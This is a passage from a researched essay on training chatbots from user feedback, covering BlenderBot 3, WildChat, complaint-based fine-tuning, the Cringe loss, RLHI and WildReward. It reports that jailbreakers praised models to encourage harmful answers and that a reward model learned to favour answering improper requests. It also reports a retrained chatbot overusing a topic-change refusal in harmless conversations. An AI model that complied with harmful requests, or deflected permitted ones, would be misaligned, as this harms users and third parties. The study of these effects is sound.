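Reactions are rarer than conversations, and some users react more often than others. On the BlenderBot 3 website, users reacted to about 5.0 percent of the chatbot's messages in ordinary conversations and about 3.1 percent in conversations that Xu and colleagues classed as adversarial.

Users also seem to have been more likely to react to bad answers. Scaling up the crowdworkers' verdicts on liked, disliked and ignored messages to the whole subset implies that users reacted to about 3 percent of the messages crowdworkers considered good and about 7 percent of those they considered bad. This helps to explain why only about half of the thumbs were up, even though the crowdworkers judged 83 percent of the chatbot's messages good. Users may also have had different standards from crowdworkers, which would account for part of the gap.

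A small invented example shows how selection can produce such a gap by itself. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 8,000 satisfy the user. Satisfied users press a button 2 percent of the time, dissatisfied users press one 8 percent of the time, and everyone who presses a button does so honestly. The developer receives 160 thumbs-up and 160 thumbs-down, and sees 50 percent approval where the true figure is 80. If s is the share of users who are satisfied, a the rate at which they react, and b the rate at which dissatisfied users react, then

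observed share of thumbs-up = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Unless everyone or no one is satisfied, the observed share equals s only when a and b are equal. If a and b differ but stay constant, the developer can still tell whether a new version is better. Raising true satisfaction from 80 to 90 percent would give 180 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, or 69 percent approval. But if the model stays the same and a redesigned button doubles the rate at which satisfied users react, the developer receives 320 thumbs-up and 160 thumbs-down, or 67 percent approval, which is almost as high even though satisfaction hasn't changed.

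More data of the same kind won't resolve this. In the original example, the developer knows only that 160 people approved, 160 disapproved and 9,680 did nothing. If everyone who did nothing was dissatisfied, true satisfaction is 1.6 percent, and if they were all satisfied, it is 98.4 percent. The importance weights that correct for neglected topics don't help much either. The developer would have to weight each reaction by the inverse of the probability that such a user reacts. That probability depends on whether the user was satisfied, which the developer doesn't know for anyone who stayed silent.

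Implicit feedback doesn't require users to click a button, but it is still selective because most of it depends on the user sending another message. Only about 41 percent of WildChat conversations go beyond one exchange. Users may leave without replying whether they got a perfect answer or gave up. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier that looks for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message, if there is one, and otherwise records the result as unknown. Among the messages it could classify, good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one in conversations about feelings, relationships and games, but by only 2.7 to one in technical help. The answers may have been better in the first group, but people may also say thank you more readily when they are chatting than when they are fixing a spreadsheet.

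The people who give positive feedback can also differ between products. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to positive feedback had the highest average quality in WildChat. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, such prompts had the lowest, and many came from people trying to jailbreak the model, who praised it to encourage harmful answers. A developer who collected praised answers from both sources would combine the preferences of two quite different groups.

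A developer can avoid the bias from selective reactions by sampling at random from all messages and having someone judge each one. Xu and colleagues did a version of this when they included messages without feedback in the crowdworkers' sample. This approach covers the messages that users didn't react to, which are the majority, but the judgments again come from annotators, who didn't need the answers.

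## What a user's reaction shows about an answer

The fourth premise is that users' reactions show which of a model's answers were good. The simplest case is a model that stays fixed while people use it, because nobody has yet trained it to win their approval. Even then, reactions are useful only if people react differently to good and bad answers. If users pressed the thumbs-up equally often for both, their reactions would contain no information about quality, however many were collected.

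### Kinds of reaction

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a report. The user may then, in rough order of effort, leave without replying, move on to another request, rephrase the request ("just the findings, please") or correct the answer ("sales fell last year, they didn't rise"). Giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is an extra step that does little for the user's task. Choosing a reason from a list adds another step, and writing advice takes the most effort.

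The reactions that take users no extra effort are the most ambiguous. Users can change the subject or go silent after either a good answer or a bad one. They usually rephrase a question because the answer failed, but sometimes because a good answer gave them a better idea of what to ask. They may say "thank you" out of politeness even when the answer didn't help. Clear verdicts are uncommon in ordinary conversation. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found none in about 82 percent of the follow-up messages it sampled from WildChat.

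### BlenderBot 3 users compared with crowdworkers

Thumbs and stated reasons are easier to check because the user has given a definite verdict. Xu and colleagues report the crowdworkers' majority judgments separately for each kind of reaction on the BlenderBot 3 website. The first two columns of figures below come from their study, and the last two are calculated from them.

| User's reaction | Messages crowdworkers judged | Share they judged good | Odds of "good" | Effect on the odds |
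|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average message | – | 83.1% | 4.9 | – |
| None | 6,207 | 82.5% | 4.7 | almost none |
| Like | 2,965 | 89.7% | 8.7 | multiplied by 1.8 |
| Dislike: other | 1,390 | 70.5% | 2.4 | divided by 2.1 |
| Dislike: nonsensical | 1,515 | 53.2% | 1.1 | divided by 4.3 |
| Dislike: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% | 0.85 | divided by 5.8 |
| Dislike: off topic | 1,495 | 38.4% | 0.62 | divided by 7.9 |

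The odds are the share of good messages divided by the share of bad ones, so the average message has odds of 83.1 / 16.9, or 4.9. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a reaction on these odds:

odds after the reaction = odds before × P(reaction | good) / P(reaction | bad)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often good and bad messages get that reaction. For a like, it is 8.7 / 4.9, or about 1.8. Since users liked about 2.3 percent of all messages, this means they liked roughly 2.4 percent of the good messages and 1.4 percent of the bad ones. For an off-topic dislike, the ratio is 0.62 / 4.9, or about one-eighth.

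Dislikes therefore contain more information than likes, but they make worse labels. A developer who treats every liked message as good will be wrong about 10 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for one who assumes that every message is good. Crowdworkers judged about 49 percent of disliked messages good, when the four kinds of dislike are weighted by how often users chose them. A developer who treats every disliked message as bad will be wrong about half the time. But a dislike still raises the chance that a message is bad from 17 to 51 percent, so it is useful for deciding which messages to examine.

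Users' stated reasons are worth collecting, because "off topic" changes the odds that a message is good nearly four times as much as "other" does. Likes were also weaker evidence in the conversations that Xu and colleagues classed as adversarial. In those conversations, 80.9 percent of liked messages were good, compared with 77.2 percent of all messages. This is a likelihood ratio of about 1.25, compared with 1.9 in ordinary conversations. Xu and colleagues still think much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine, because users and crowdworkers did not disagree much more there than elsewhere.

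Weak evidence can become strong when many people supply it independently. Three independent likes would each multiply the odds that a message was good by 1.8, raising the probability from 83 to about 96 percent. A shop can combine reviews of a kettle this way because many people buy the same kettle. A chatbot usually writes each answer for one person, so only that person can review it. To combine reactions, a developer has to train a model that generalises across similar answers, or compare averages for whole versions of a product.

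### Crowdworkers as the standard

These calculations treat the crowdworkers' majority judgment as correct. This conflicts with the argument for learning from users, which starts from the claim that annotators' data is a poor match for real use. If a user and three crowdworkers disagree about an answer, the user may have been careless, or the crowdworkers may have missed what the user wanted.

The figures fit both explanations. Suppose first that the crowdworkers are always right. Then about one like in ten is a mistake, as are 38 percent of off-topic dislikes. Now suppose instead that these users are always right, and that the crowdworkers approve 89.7 percent of truly good messages and 38.4 percent of truly bad ones. If 87 percent of all messages are truly good, the crowdworkers will approve

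0.87 × 89.7 + 0.13 × 38.4 ≈ 83 percent

of them, which matches the average that Xu and colleagues report. In this second case, a like proves that an answer was good. The truth is presumably somewhere between the two, but the comparison can't show where.

The cause of the disagreement probably depends on which reason the user selected. Crowdworkers can often see from the text that a reply is off topic. But the option listed in the table as "nonsensical" was "nonsensical or incorrect" on the website, and a user who knows the subject may recognise a false statement that crowdworkers accept. Both groups may also approve of the same fluent but false answer, so their agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct.

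Annotators can also be an unreliable standard. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators compared each of 175 pairs of conversations and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, or called it a tie. They agreed 47.4 percent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.19 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When neither called a tie, they agreed 65.1 percent of the time. The BlenderBot 3 verdicts may be more reliable, because judging whether a single message is good is probably easier than comparing conversations, and a majority of three is steadier than one person.

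One alternative is to use the users' own ratings as the standard. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which 90 Chinese users planned meals, gifts, trips and courses of study, and rated each answer from 1 to 5. When language models judged the answers by general criteria, their scores correlated with the users' ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.36 for a model that also had a summary of the same person's earlier ratings. Reusing that person's rating of the most similar earlier case gave 0.33.

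These judges were language models, so the result doesn't directly measure human annotators. It does suggest that a rating depends on the person as well as the answer: some users rarely give a 5, and some want detail that others find tiresome. Using satisfaction as the standard removes the circularity, but it measures whether this user liked the answer rather than whether the answer was good.

### Feedback in the user's next message

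Where people don't press buttons, a developer has to look for feedback in what they type. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort such feedback into five types. Four are negative:

- repeating or rephrasing the request
- pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it
- pointing out an error without explaining how to fix it
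- asking for something that the answer should have included, which they call asking for clarification

The fifth is positive, such as thanks or praise.

For a study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, one author read the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange in LMSYS-Chat-1M and set aside those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all: 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 31 messages that pointed out an error, and 9 positive comments. The researchers find the imbalance unsurprising, since users may get a better answer by correcting a model but not by thanking it.

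They also argue that feedback has become more common as models have improved. In an earlier count, 100 conversations with the 2019 self-feeding chatbot contained only 11 cases of feedback. But that chatbot's users were crowdworkers, who had less reason to complain about a bad answer, so some of the increase may be due to the change in users.

Liu and colleagues used the same five types but labelled every user message after the first, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues had marked only the messages that contained feedback. Their labels cover 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. Two of them labelled about half the conversations independently and agreed well on which messages contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.70. Liu and colleagues found that feedback made up more than half of users' messages in the later stages of conversations. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, however, they reused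 the conversations in which the earlier team had already found feedback, so their labels can't show how common feedback is in that dataset as a whole.

Finding feedback automatically proved much harder. Don-Yehiya and colleagues built a detector from Mixtral, an open language model. It found 58 of the 101 real cases and raised 76 false alarms, many of which they considered debatable. In one, a user asked a chatbot how it worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The detector labelled this a request for clarification, but the author had read it as a new question. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the definitions and some examples. On the fully labelled conversations, it found 36 percent of the feedback, and 61 percent of the messages it flagged contained feedback. When it had to distinguish complaints, praise and messages without feedback, only 30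 percent of the messages it labelled as complaints were complaints. Both teams used their detectors to select training data, which therefore contained many mislabelled messages.

A better detector might not solve the problem, because some messages don't reveal what the user thought. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether users' next messages revealed their dissatisfaction, using 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had themselves marked the answers that dissatisfied them. They scored each detector by its average precision as it flagged more messages. Random guessing would score 17.8 percent, the share of messages that followed a dissatisfying answer, and the best detectors scored about 33 percent.

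One of the best, a small language model trained on the users' messages, scored 33.1. The same model scored 32.0 when it read only the chatbot's answers, so the users' messages were barely more informative than the answers. GPT-5.1, which was not trained for the task, did better with users' messages than with answers (25.9 compared with 20.3), but its score fell to 19.9 when it had both. Saito and colleagues suggest that it mistook ordinary changes of topic for dissatisfaction. In one case, a satisfied user had pasted in the next line of code.

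Some detectors did better when they compared a message with the same user's previous one. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then replied "SHORTER", which is hard to interpret without the earlier request. Every method was far from reliable. The dataset has only 824 messages, so small differences between methods mean little.

### Praise for answers to improper requests

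Even a detector that found all the praise would not show a developer what people were praising. In each of the two datasets, Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 prompts that had led to praise with 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. In both, an automatic tool for measuring toxic language gave slightly higher scores to the prompts that had led to praise. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests it could have refused.

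Those users may have been sincere, since they got what they asked for, but their praise was poor evidence that the model should give such answers. Complaints had less of this problem. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3 percent of answers in every group and were not noticeably more common before complaints, so most complaints seemed to be about poor answers. They therefore focused on complaints for training.

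### Training on complaints

Users who complain about an answer often say what they wanted instead, which a thumbs-down alone does not show. To test whether this extra information helps, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of replacement for answers that had drawn complaints. They gave the model only the original request for a "fresh" answer, and added the old answer and the complaint for a "revised" one. As a control, they also collected fresh answers to randomly chosen requests.

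Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna, which was already a chatbot, and Mistral, a pre-trained model, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. Both models have 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 then scored them on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions written by researchers. WildBench has 1,024 longer questions from real users' conversations, and Liu and colleagues used 500 of them. Higher scores are better, and WildBench scores can be negative.

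| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| **LMSYS-Chat-1M** | | | | |
| Random requests, fresh answers | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| Complaints, fresh answers | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| Complaints, revised answers | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| **WildChat** | | | | |
| Random requests, fresh answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
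| Complaints, fresh answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Complaints, revised answers | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, training on revised answers beat the random control in three of the four comparisons. On WildBench, it did worse than the control in all four, and Vicuna did worse than it had before the training. Selecting requests that had drawn complaints, without using the content of the complaints, also brought no gain on WildBench. Most of Mistral's improvement also appeared in the random control, so that part came from imitating a stronger model, not from users' feedback.

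The method's failure on WildBench is a problem for the argument. WildBench's questions come from the same source as WildChat, so it is much closer to real use than MT-Bench. If the aim of learning from users is to serve real requests better, WildBench is the more relevant test.

### Why a complaint may not lead to a better training answer

A complaint can be clear and still describe only one person's wishes. Suppose 100 people ask for a summary of the same report and receive one page. Eighty are content and say nothing, 15 ask for something shorter, and 5 ask for more detail. A training set built from these complaints would contain 15 short summaries, 5 long ones, and no one-page summaries. A model that learns the most common answer in this set will write short summaries, which suit 15 of the 100 people, whereas the one-page summary suited 80. This happens even though the developer read every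 complaint correctly, because only people with unusual wishes complained.

Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the WildBench results. WildBench questions average about 500 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench, and usually specify what the person wants. Training on revised answers encourages a model to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow detailed instructions less closely. Liu and colleagues also suggest that targeted corrections may help with easy tasks but not with hard ones.

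Their comparison of the two kinds of answer supports the first explanation. A reward model given only the original request scored the revised answer above the fresh one in 19 percent of cases from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 9 percent from WildChat. When it was also given the complaint, these figures rose to 48 and 44 percent. The revised answers clearly reflected the complaint, but this made them look worse as answers to the original request, and the training used them as answers to that request.

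The revised answers did not win even when the reward model saw the complaint, which is more surprising. One possible reason is that the complaints concerned mistakes that GPT-4o-mini would not have made. Its fresh answers, written without seeing the complaint, beat the original ones in 81 percent of cases from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 89 percent from WildChat when the scoring took the complaint into account. The revised answers may also have kept faults from the weak originals.

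A developer who already has the strongest model available can't copy a better one, so complaints might be more useful to that developer than they were in this experiment. The original conversations offer some evidence for this, because complaints did help there, while the same user was still waiting for the answer. Taking the complaint into account, the reward model scored the chatbot's second attempt higher than its first in 58 percent of cases from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 74 percent from WildChat, where the chatbots were OpenAI's GPT models.

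### Where the two studies disagree

Don-Yehiya and colleagues got more hopeful results from training. They ran their detector over all the longer conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with roughly 15 negative for each positive. They then fine-tuned three pre-trained models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned models to the originals in 69 to 81.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the model.

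The accuracy of the labels explains some of the difference between the studies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a model to imitate praised answers, and their detector never confused praise with complaints in the test. Liu and colleagues trained mainly on rewritten versions of answers that had drawn complaints, and their detector identified complaints poorly. Mislabelled messages would make Liu and colleagues' complaint data more like their random data and hide some of any benefit. That can't explain why revised answers did worse than the control, but mistaking an ordinary follow-up question for a complaint could, because GPT-4o-mini would then rewrite a good answer to suit a different request.

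Almost any reasonable chat data will improve a pre-trained model, so a comparison with the original model doesn't show how much selecting for praise helped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning one version of Mistral on praised answers and another on the same number of randomly chosen conversations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the first version beat the original model 78 percent of the time and the second 75 percent. With two other automatic judges, the gap between the versions was 4 and 6 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to chat, and selecting for praise added a few points.

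Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained the fine-tuned Mistral further with KTO, a method that learns from examples individually labelled good or bad, and its win rate rose from 78 to 79 percent. Liu and colleagues also used KTO, to encourage answers that users had praised and discourage those they had complained about. Mistral's MT-Bench score rose from 3.09 to 3.88 with data from LMSYS-Chat-1M and to 5.08 with data from WildChat. Vicuna, which could already chat, stayed at about 6.1 on MT-Bench, but its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one dataset and to 24.3 with the other.

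The two studies also used different comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mainly measured whether a model beat its own untrained version on conversations from OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on feedback worked better than training on ordinary conversations with answers from the same strong model. On that harder comparison, the studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Praise helped a little for a model not previously trained for conversation, and complaints helped on short questions but not on long ones from real users.

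## Training methods and the gains they have produced

Developers can use people's reactions to train a model to imitate praised answers or avoid ones that drew complaints. They can also use the same reactions to train a reward model, which then scores answers that nobody rated. Meta's researchers compared several of these methods on crowdworkers' feedback, and later used the public's conversations with BlenderBot 3 to train its successor.

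### Kinds of feedback compared on FITS

In FITS, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers mark each reply as good or bad, describe any problem in a free-text comment and correct the part of the system at fault. Workers rewrote poor search queries, selected the relevant passage if the chatbot had overlooked a useful search result, and wrote a better reply for any other fault. Xu and colleagues call this modular feedback because each correction can train a separate module of the chatbot.

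Researchers tested the feedback on two chatbots with roughly 3 billion parameters each, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. Comments and corrections are text, so they could fine-tune the chatbots on them directly. Good and bad marks required other methods. In reranking, the chatbot writes several candidate replies and a reward model picks the best, which leaves the chatbot unchanged. A method called DIRECTOR gives the chatbot a second output, which estimates whether each possible next token belongs in a good reply. The chatbot combines this estimate with its ordinary prediction as it writes, so it can produce a good reply even when none of its usual candidates would have been good.

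Crowdworkers then talked to the retrained chatbots and marked their replies. The table gives the percentage they considered good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Free-text comments | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Good or bad marks, with reranking | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Good or bad marks, with DIRECTOR | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Better replies written by workers | 40.3 | 52.2 |
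| Modular feedback | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Modular feedback and marks, with DIRECTOR | 47.0 | 59.1 |

Every kind of feedback helped, and the most detailed kind helped most. But SeeKeR gained 9.8 points from simple marks and modular feedback together, and 6.2 of those came from the marks. For BlenderBot 2, the marks contributed 4.6 of 13.8 points. This matters for a public product, where people may press a button but will seldom rewrite a search query. Xu and colleagues warn that asking for detailed feedback might put users off altogether, but their experiment couldn't test this because all the feedback came from paid workers on Mechanical Turk.

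In a second round, the researchers collected feedback on the improved chatbots and trained SeeKeR again. On tasks absent from the training data, the overlap between its replies and reference replies rose from 20.9 to 21.5, a small gain on an automatic measure. Feedback on small chatbots also seemed to help a much larger one. BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion parameters, reached 64.8 percent good replies after training on the modular feedback. Its pre-trained base model, given a few examples in the prompt, reached 43.0 percent. BlenderBot 3 had also trained on many other dialogue datasets, which presumably account for part of this difference.

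### The BlenderBot 3x reward model

The public deployment produced millions of messages, but users reacted to few of them. To label the rest, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to classify a message as good or bad. They compared models trained on users' reactions, on crowdworkers' labels for messages from the same deployment, and on both.

| Labels used to train the reward model | Accuracy on annotators' test labels |
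|---|---|
| 94,428 reactions from users | 80.7% |
| Users' reactions, after removing unreliable users | 82.0% |
| 22,928 labels from crowdworkers | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered reactions | 89.2% |

The crowdworkers' labels were much more useful for this test than the users' reactions. About a quarter as many labels cut the error rate from 19.3 to 11.2 percent, and adding the users' filtered reactions lowered it by only another 0.4 percentage points.

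However, the test favoured the crowdworkers because its correct answers were also annotators' labels. Xu and colleagues used only messages on which three annotators agreed. A reward model that had learned something users cared about but annotators overlooked would have scored lower for it. The crowdworkers had also labelled messages from both sides of the conversation, whereas users reacted only to the chatbot's. The result therefore shows that annotators' labels predict annotators' judgments better than users' reactions do, but not that annotators are better judges.

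For the later experiments, the researchers added public safety datasets to the training data. Accuracy on the main test fell slightly, to 87.5 percent, but accuracy at separating safe from unsafe messages rose from 87.6 to 98.2 percent.

### Learning from bad replies with the Cringe loss

The reward model could now label every message the chatbot had sent as good or bad. The researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the good messages in the usual way, by raising the probability of each token. For the bad messages, they used a method from *The CRINGE Loss* (2022). A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce, and this one is large when the chatbot gives a token from a bad message a higher probability than a plausible alternative.

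Suppose that a user asked about pasta and the chatbot answered "I love trains". When the procedure reaches "trains", it draws an alternative from the tokens the chatbot itself considered most likely at that point, perhaps "cooking". If s is the raw score that the chatbot gives a token before turning scores into probabilities, then

loss = log(1 + e^(s(trains) − s(cooking)))

If "trains" scores 3 and "cooking" scores 2, the loss is about 1.31. Training lowers the score of "trains" and raises that of "cooking". Once the scores reach 1 and 3, the loss is about 0.13, and pushing them further apart barely reduces it. The procedure does the same for every token in the bad reply, including harmless ones such as "I", because the label doesn't show which word was wrong.

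The researchers then tried different uses of the deployment data on the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. They measured the reward model's average score for the chatbot's replies and how much the wording overlapped with replies written by members of their laboratory.

| Data added to training | Reward model score | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| All users' messages, as examples to imitate | 79.0% | 15.27 |
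| All the chatbot's messages, as examples to imitate | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Only messages that users had rated | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| All the chatbot's messages, labelled by a reward model trained on users' reactions | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| The same, labelled by the full reward model, good messages only | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| The same, good and bad messages | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

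Training BlenderBot 3 to imitate its users made it worse, although the same approach had worked in LIGHT. Crowdworkers judged a third of the users' messages to be bad, and the test measured the chatbot's side of the conversation, while users had not been trying to talk like a chatbot. Training directly on users' ratings also helped little, because they covered fewer than one in twenty of the chatbot's messages. Using the same ratings to train a reward model, which could then score the unrated messages, was far more effective.

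After the first round, the researchers had the improved chatbot write new replies, labelled these with the reward model, and trained it again. This second round probably helped because it used on-policy data, meaning replies from the same version of the model that they were training. The new labels therefore covered mistakes the chatbot was still making.

The reward model both labelled the training data and scored the results, so a chatbot could improve its score by learning that model's quirks. Word overlap is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the reward model. Labels derived only from users' reactions produced 6.2 of the 7.1 points that one round with the full reward model gained on the reward model's score, but only about a quarter of the gain in word overlap. Users' judgments were therefore useful on their own, but the best results came from combining users' conversations with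 annotators' judgments.

### Training for safety

A round of training on good and bad messages improved the small chatbot's replies on average but did not make them safer. In the most hostile conversations, the updated safety classifier judged 59.8 percent of the chatbot's replies safe, down from 64.2 percent before the training. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened because the reward model covered many qualities besides safety and labelled some unsafe messages as good.

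They first tried treating unsafe replies as additional bad examples. This raised the share of safe replies to 64.8 percent, about the same as for the original chatbot. But the retrained chatbot was often incoherent, perhaps because it had learned what to avoid but had few examples of what to write on a sensitive subject. They then gave it a stock sentence proposing a change of topic as an example. This made 99.4 percent of replies safe, but the chatbot also used the sentence in harmless conversations, and its reward model score fell to 39.7 percent.

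The researchers solved this by varying the sentence so that it named the topic, and by including harmless conversations in which the same sentence was labelled a bad reply. The chatbot then gave safe replies 99.6 percent of the time, and its reward model score returned to its earlier level of 90.4 percent. The difficult situations came from users' conversations, but the researchers had to write the right response themselves.

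### BlenderBot 3x with crowdworkers and users

The researchers trained the full-size chatbot in three rounds. They discarded apparently good replies from conversations with users who had written unsafe messages. In the second round, they noticed that the reward model did not detect some obvious faults, so they added simple rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation. They accepted a label only if its estimated probability was above 80 percent.

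Crowdworkers then rated each version's replies in 213 deployment conversations that had been safe up to that point. They judged 85.3 percent of the original chatbot's replies good, and 88.7, 90.9 and 94.4 percent after the successive rounds, so the share of bad replies fell by more than half. They followed the same procedure as the crowdworkers who had labelled the training data, so the gain is strong evidence that the chatbot improved by crowdworkers' standards. Because the conversations were safe, the comparison provides little evidence about how the chatbot responds to hostile users.

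The researchers also put BlenderBot 3x on the public website, where users could judge it. Across 957 conversations, users liked 3.47 percent of its messages, compared with 2.12 percent for the original chatbot, and disliked 1.40 percent, compared with 1.63 percent. If the conversations were of the usual length and split evenly between the two chatbots, BlenderBot 3x received roughly 200 likes and 80 dislikes, and the original received roughly 120 likes and 95 dislikes. The difference in likes is probably real, unless a few users supplied many of them, but the difference in dislikes could easily be due to chance.

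Crowdworkers found nonsensical replies about half as common in BlenderBot 3x as in the earlier chatbot, but users complained about them slightly more often, in 0.52 percent of messages compared with 0.38 percent. The numbers are too small to tell which group was right. Both groups found that BlenderBot 3x went off topic less often.

### Rewriting answers from users' follow-up messages

BlenderBot 3x reduced each reaction to a label of good or bad. More recent methods try to use the content of users' follow-up messages, and most start from public collections of conversations such as WildChat. Those conversations ended before the training began, so the people in them never reacted to the model that learned from them.

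*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods of reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In both, a language model first reads a user's past conversations and writes a short description of that person's preferences, called a persona. A persona might record that someone likes statistics and dislikes long introductions.

The first method, user-guided rewriting, uses messages in which a person tries again and gives feedback, such as "Could you provide more details?" A language model classified 26.5 percent of user messages in WildChat as this type. The model being trained rewrites its earlier answer to address the feedback. Each rewrite and its original form a pair, with the rewrite labelled as better.

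The researchers train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to prefer the better answer in each pair. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives an answer y, given the conversation and the persona, and π₀(y) the probability before training. Then

margin = log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))

If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the margin is log 4, or about 1.39. DPO increases log(1 / (1 + e^(−β × margin))), where β controls how strongly the model responds. InstructGPT's reward model used the same logistic function, the fraction inside the log, to predict which of two answers a person would choose.

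The second method, user-based rewards, works even when a user has sent only one message. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model scores them using the user's persona as context. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair for DPO. The user supplies the request and, indirectly, the persona, but doesn't judge any of the answers.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and included two controls. In one, the model rewrote its answers without the feedback. In the other, the reward model scored answers without the persona. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version won. On WildChat requests, OpenAI's o3 compared each version's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard benchmark for following instructions, GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, and the scores include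 a correction for longer answers.

| Training | WildChat requests | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites with feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 |
| Rewards without personas | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Rewards with personas | 51.3 | 77.9 |

Rewriting without feedback gained 13.8 points on both WildChat requests and AlpacaEval. Feedback added another 5.7 points on WildChat but only 0.5 on AlpacaEval, and personas added 3.4 points on WildChat and 0.9 on AlpacaEval. Most of the improvement therefore came from other parts of the training, and information about users helped mainly on WildChat, where the test took their individual preferences into account. The o3 judge in that test used a persona drawn from the user's history, so the test favoured the kind of personalisation the methods aimed for.

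Filtering had a larger effect than the feedback itself. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original answer, and applied a second filter for overall quality. Without these filters, the improvement on the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Many of the rewrites must have been useless or harmful, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that complaint-based revisions can make a model worse on real requests. Jin and colleagues also found that training on pairs worked better than imitating the preferred answers, which was Liu and colleagues' main method.

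To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, the researchers had Llama reconstruct the chatbot's side of each conversation from the surrounding messages. This gave the training data an unusual weakness, because the user was responding to ChatGPT's original answer and might have complained about a fault that Llama's version didn't have.

In a small human evaluation, ten participants each judged 50 answers. They preferred the models trained with rewriting to the original Llama 72.6 percent of the time, and those trained with user-based rewards 74.0 percent of the time. The participants judged answers to other people's requests, as annotators do. Separately, feedback from simulated users who pointed out errors in solutions to mathematics problems raised the average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent.

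### WildReward

A reward model can score answers to new requests, whereas rewriting produces training data only for requests that someone has already made. For this reason, Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, on WildChat. A language model sorted users' follow-up messages into five levels: rejection, correction, neutral, engagement and satisfaction. A relevant follow-up question counted as engagement because the researchers assumed that people ask more about an answer they found useful. They checked for positive reactions near the neutral messages in the same conversation, counted some of those messages as approval, and dropped the rest. This left about 186,000 rated answers.

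The four remaining levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. WildReward therefore estimates three probabilities for an answer: that its level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is

R = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

An answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6, between a correction and engagement. Because the scale is fixed, a developer can compare answers to different questions, which is harder with a reward model that has learned only to choose the better answer in a pair.

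The larger version of WildReward, with 8 billion parameters, had mixed results on benchmarks for reward models. It scored 86.0 on RewardBench, lower than seven of the eight conventional reward models in the comparison. But it scored highest on the hard part of RM-Bench, with 69.7 against 62.8 for the best conventional model. This part tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one with a more appealing style. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong, and that WildReward learned from these complaints.

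Some users had complained when the chatbot rightly refused an improper request. The researchers found about 572 such cases, 0.3 percent of the data, and corrected their labels. Without this correction, the smaller version's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent. Its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0 to 97.0 percent, because it had learned to favour answering nearly always. A developer who checked only the average quality of the labels would probably have missed this problem.

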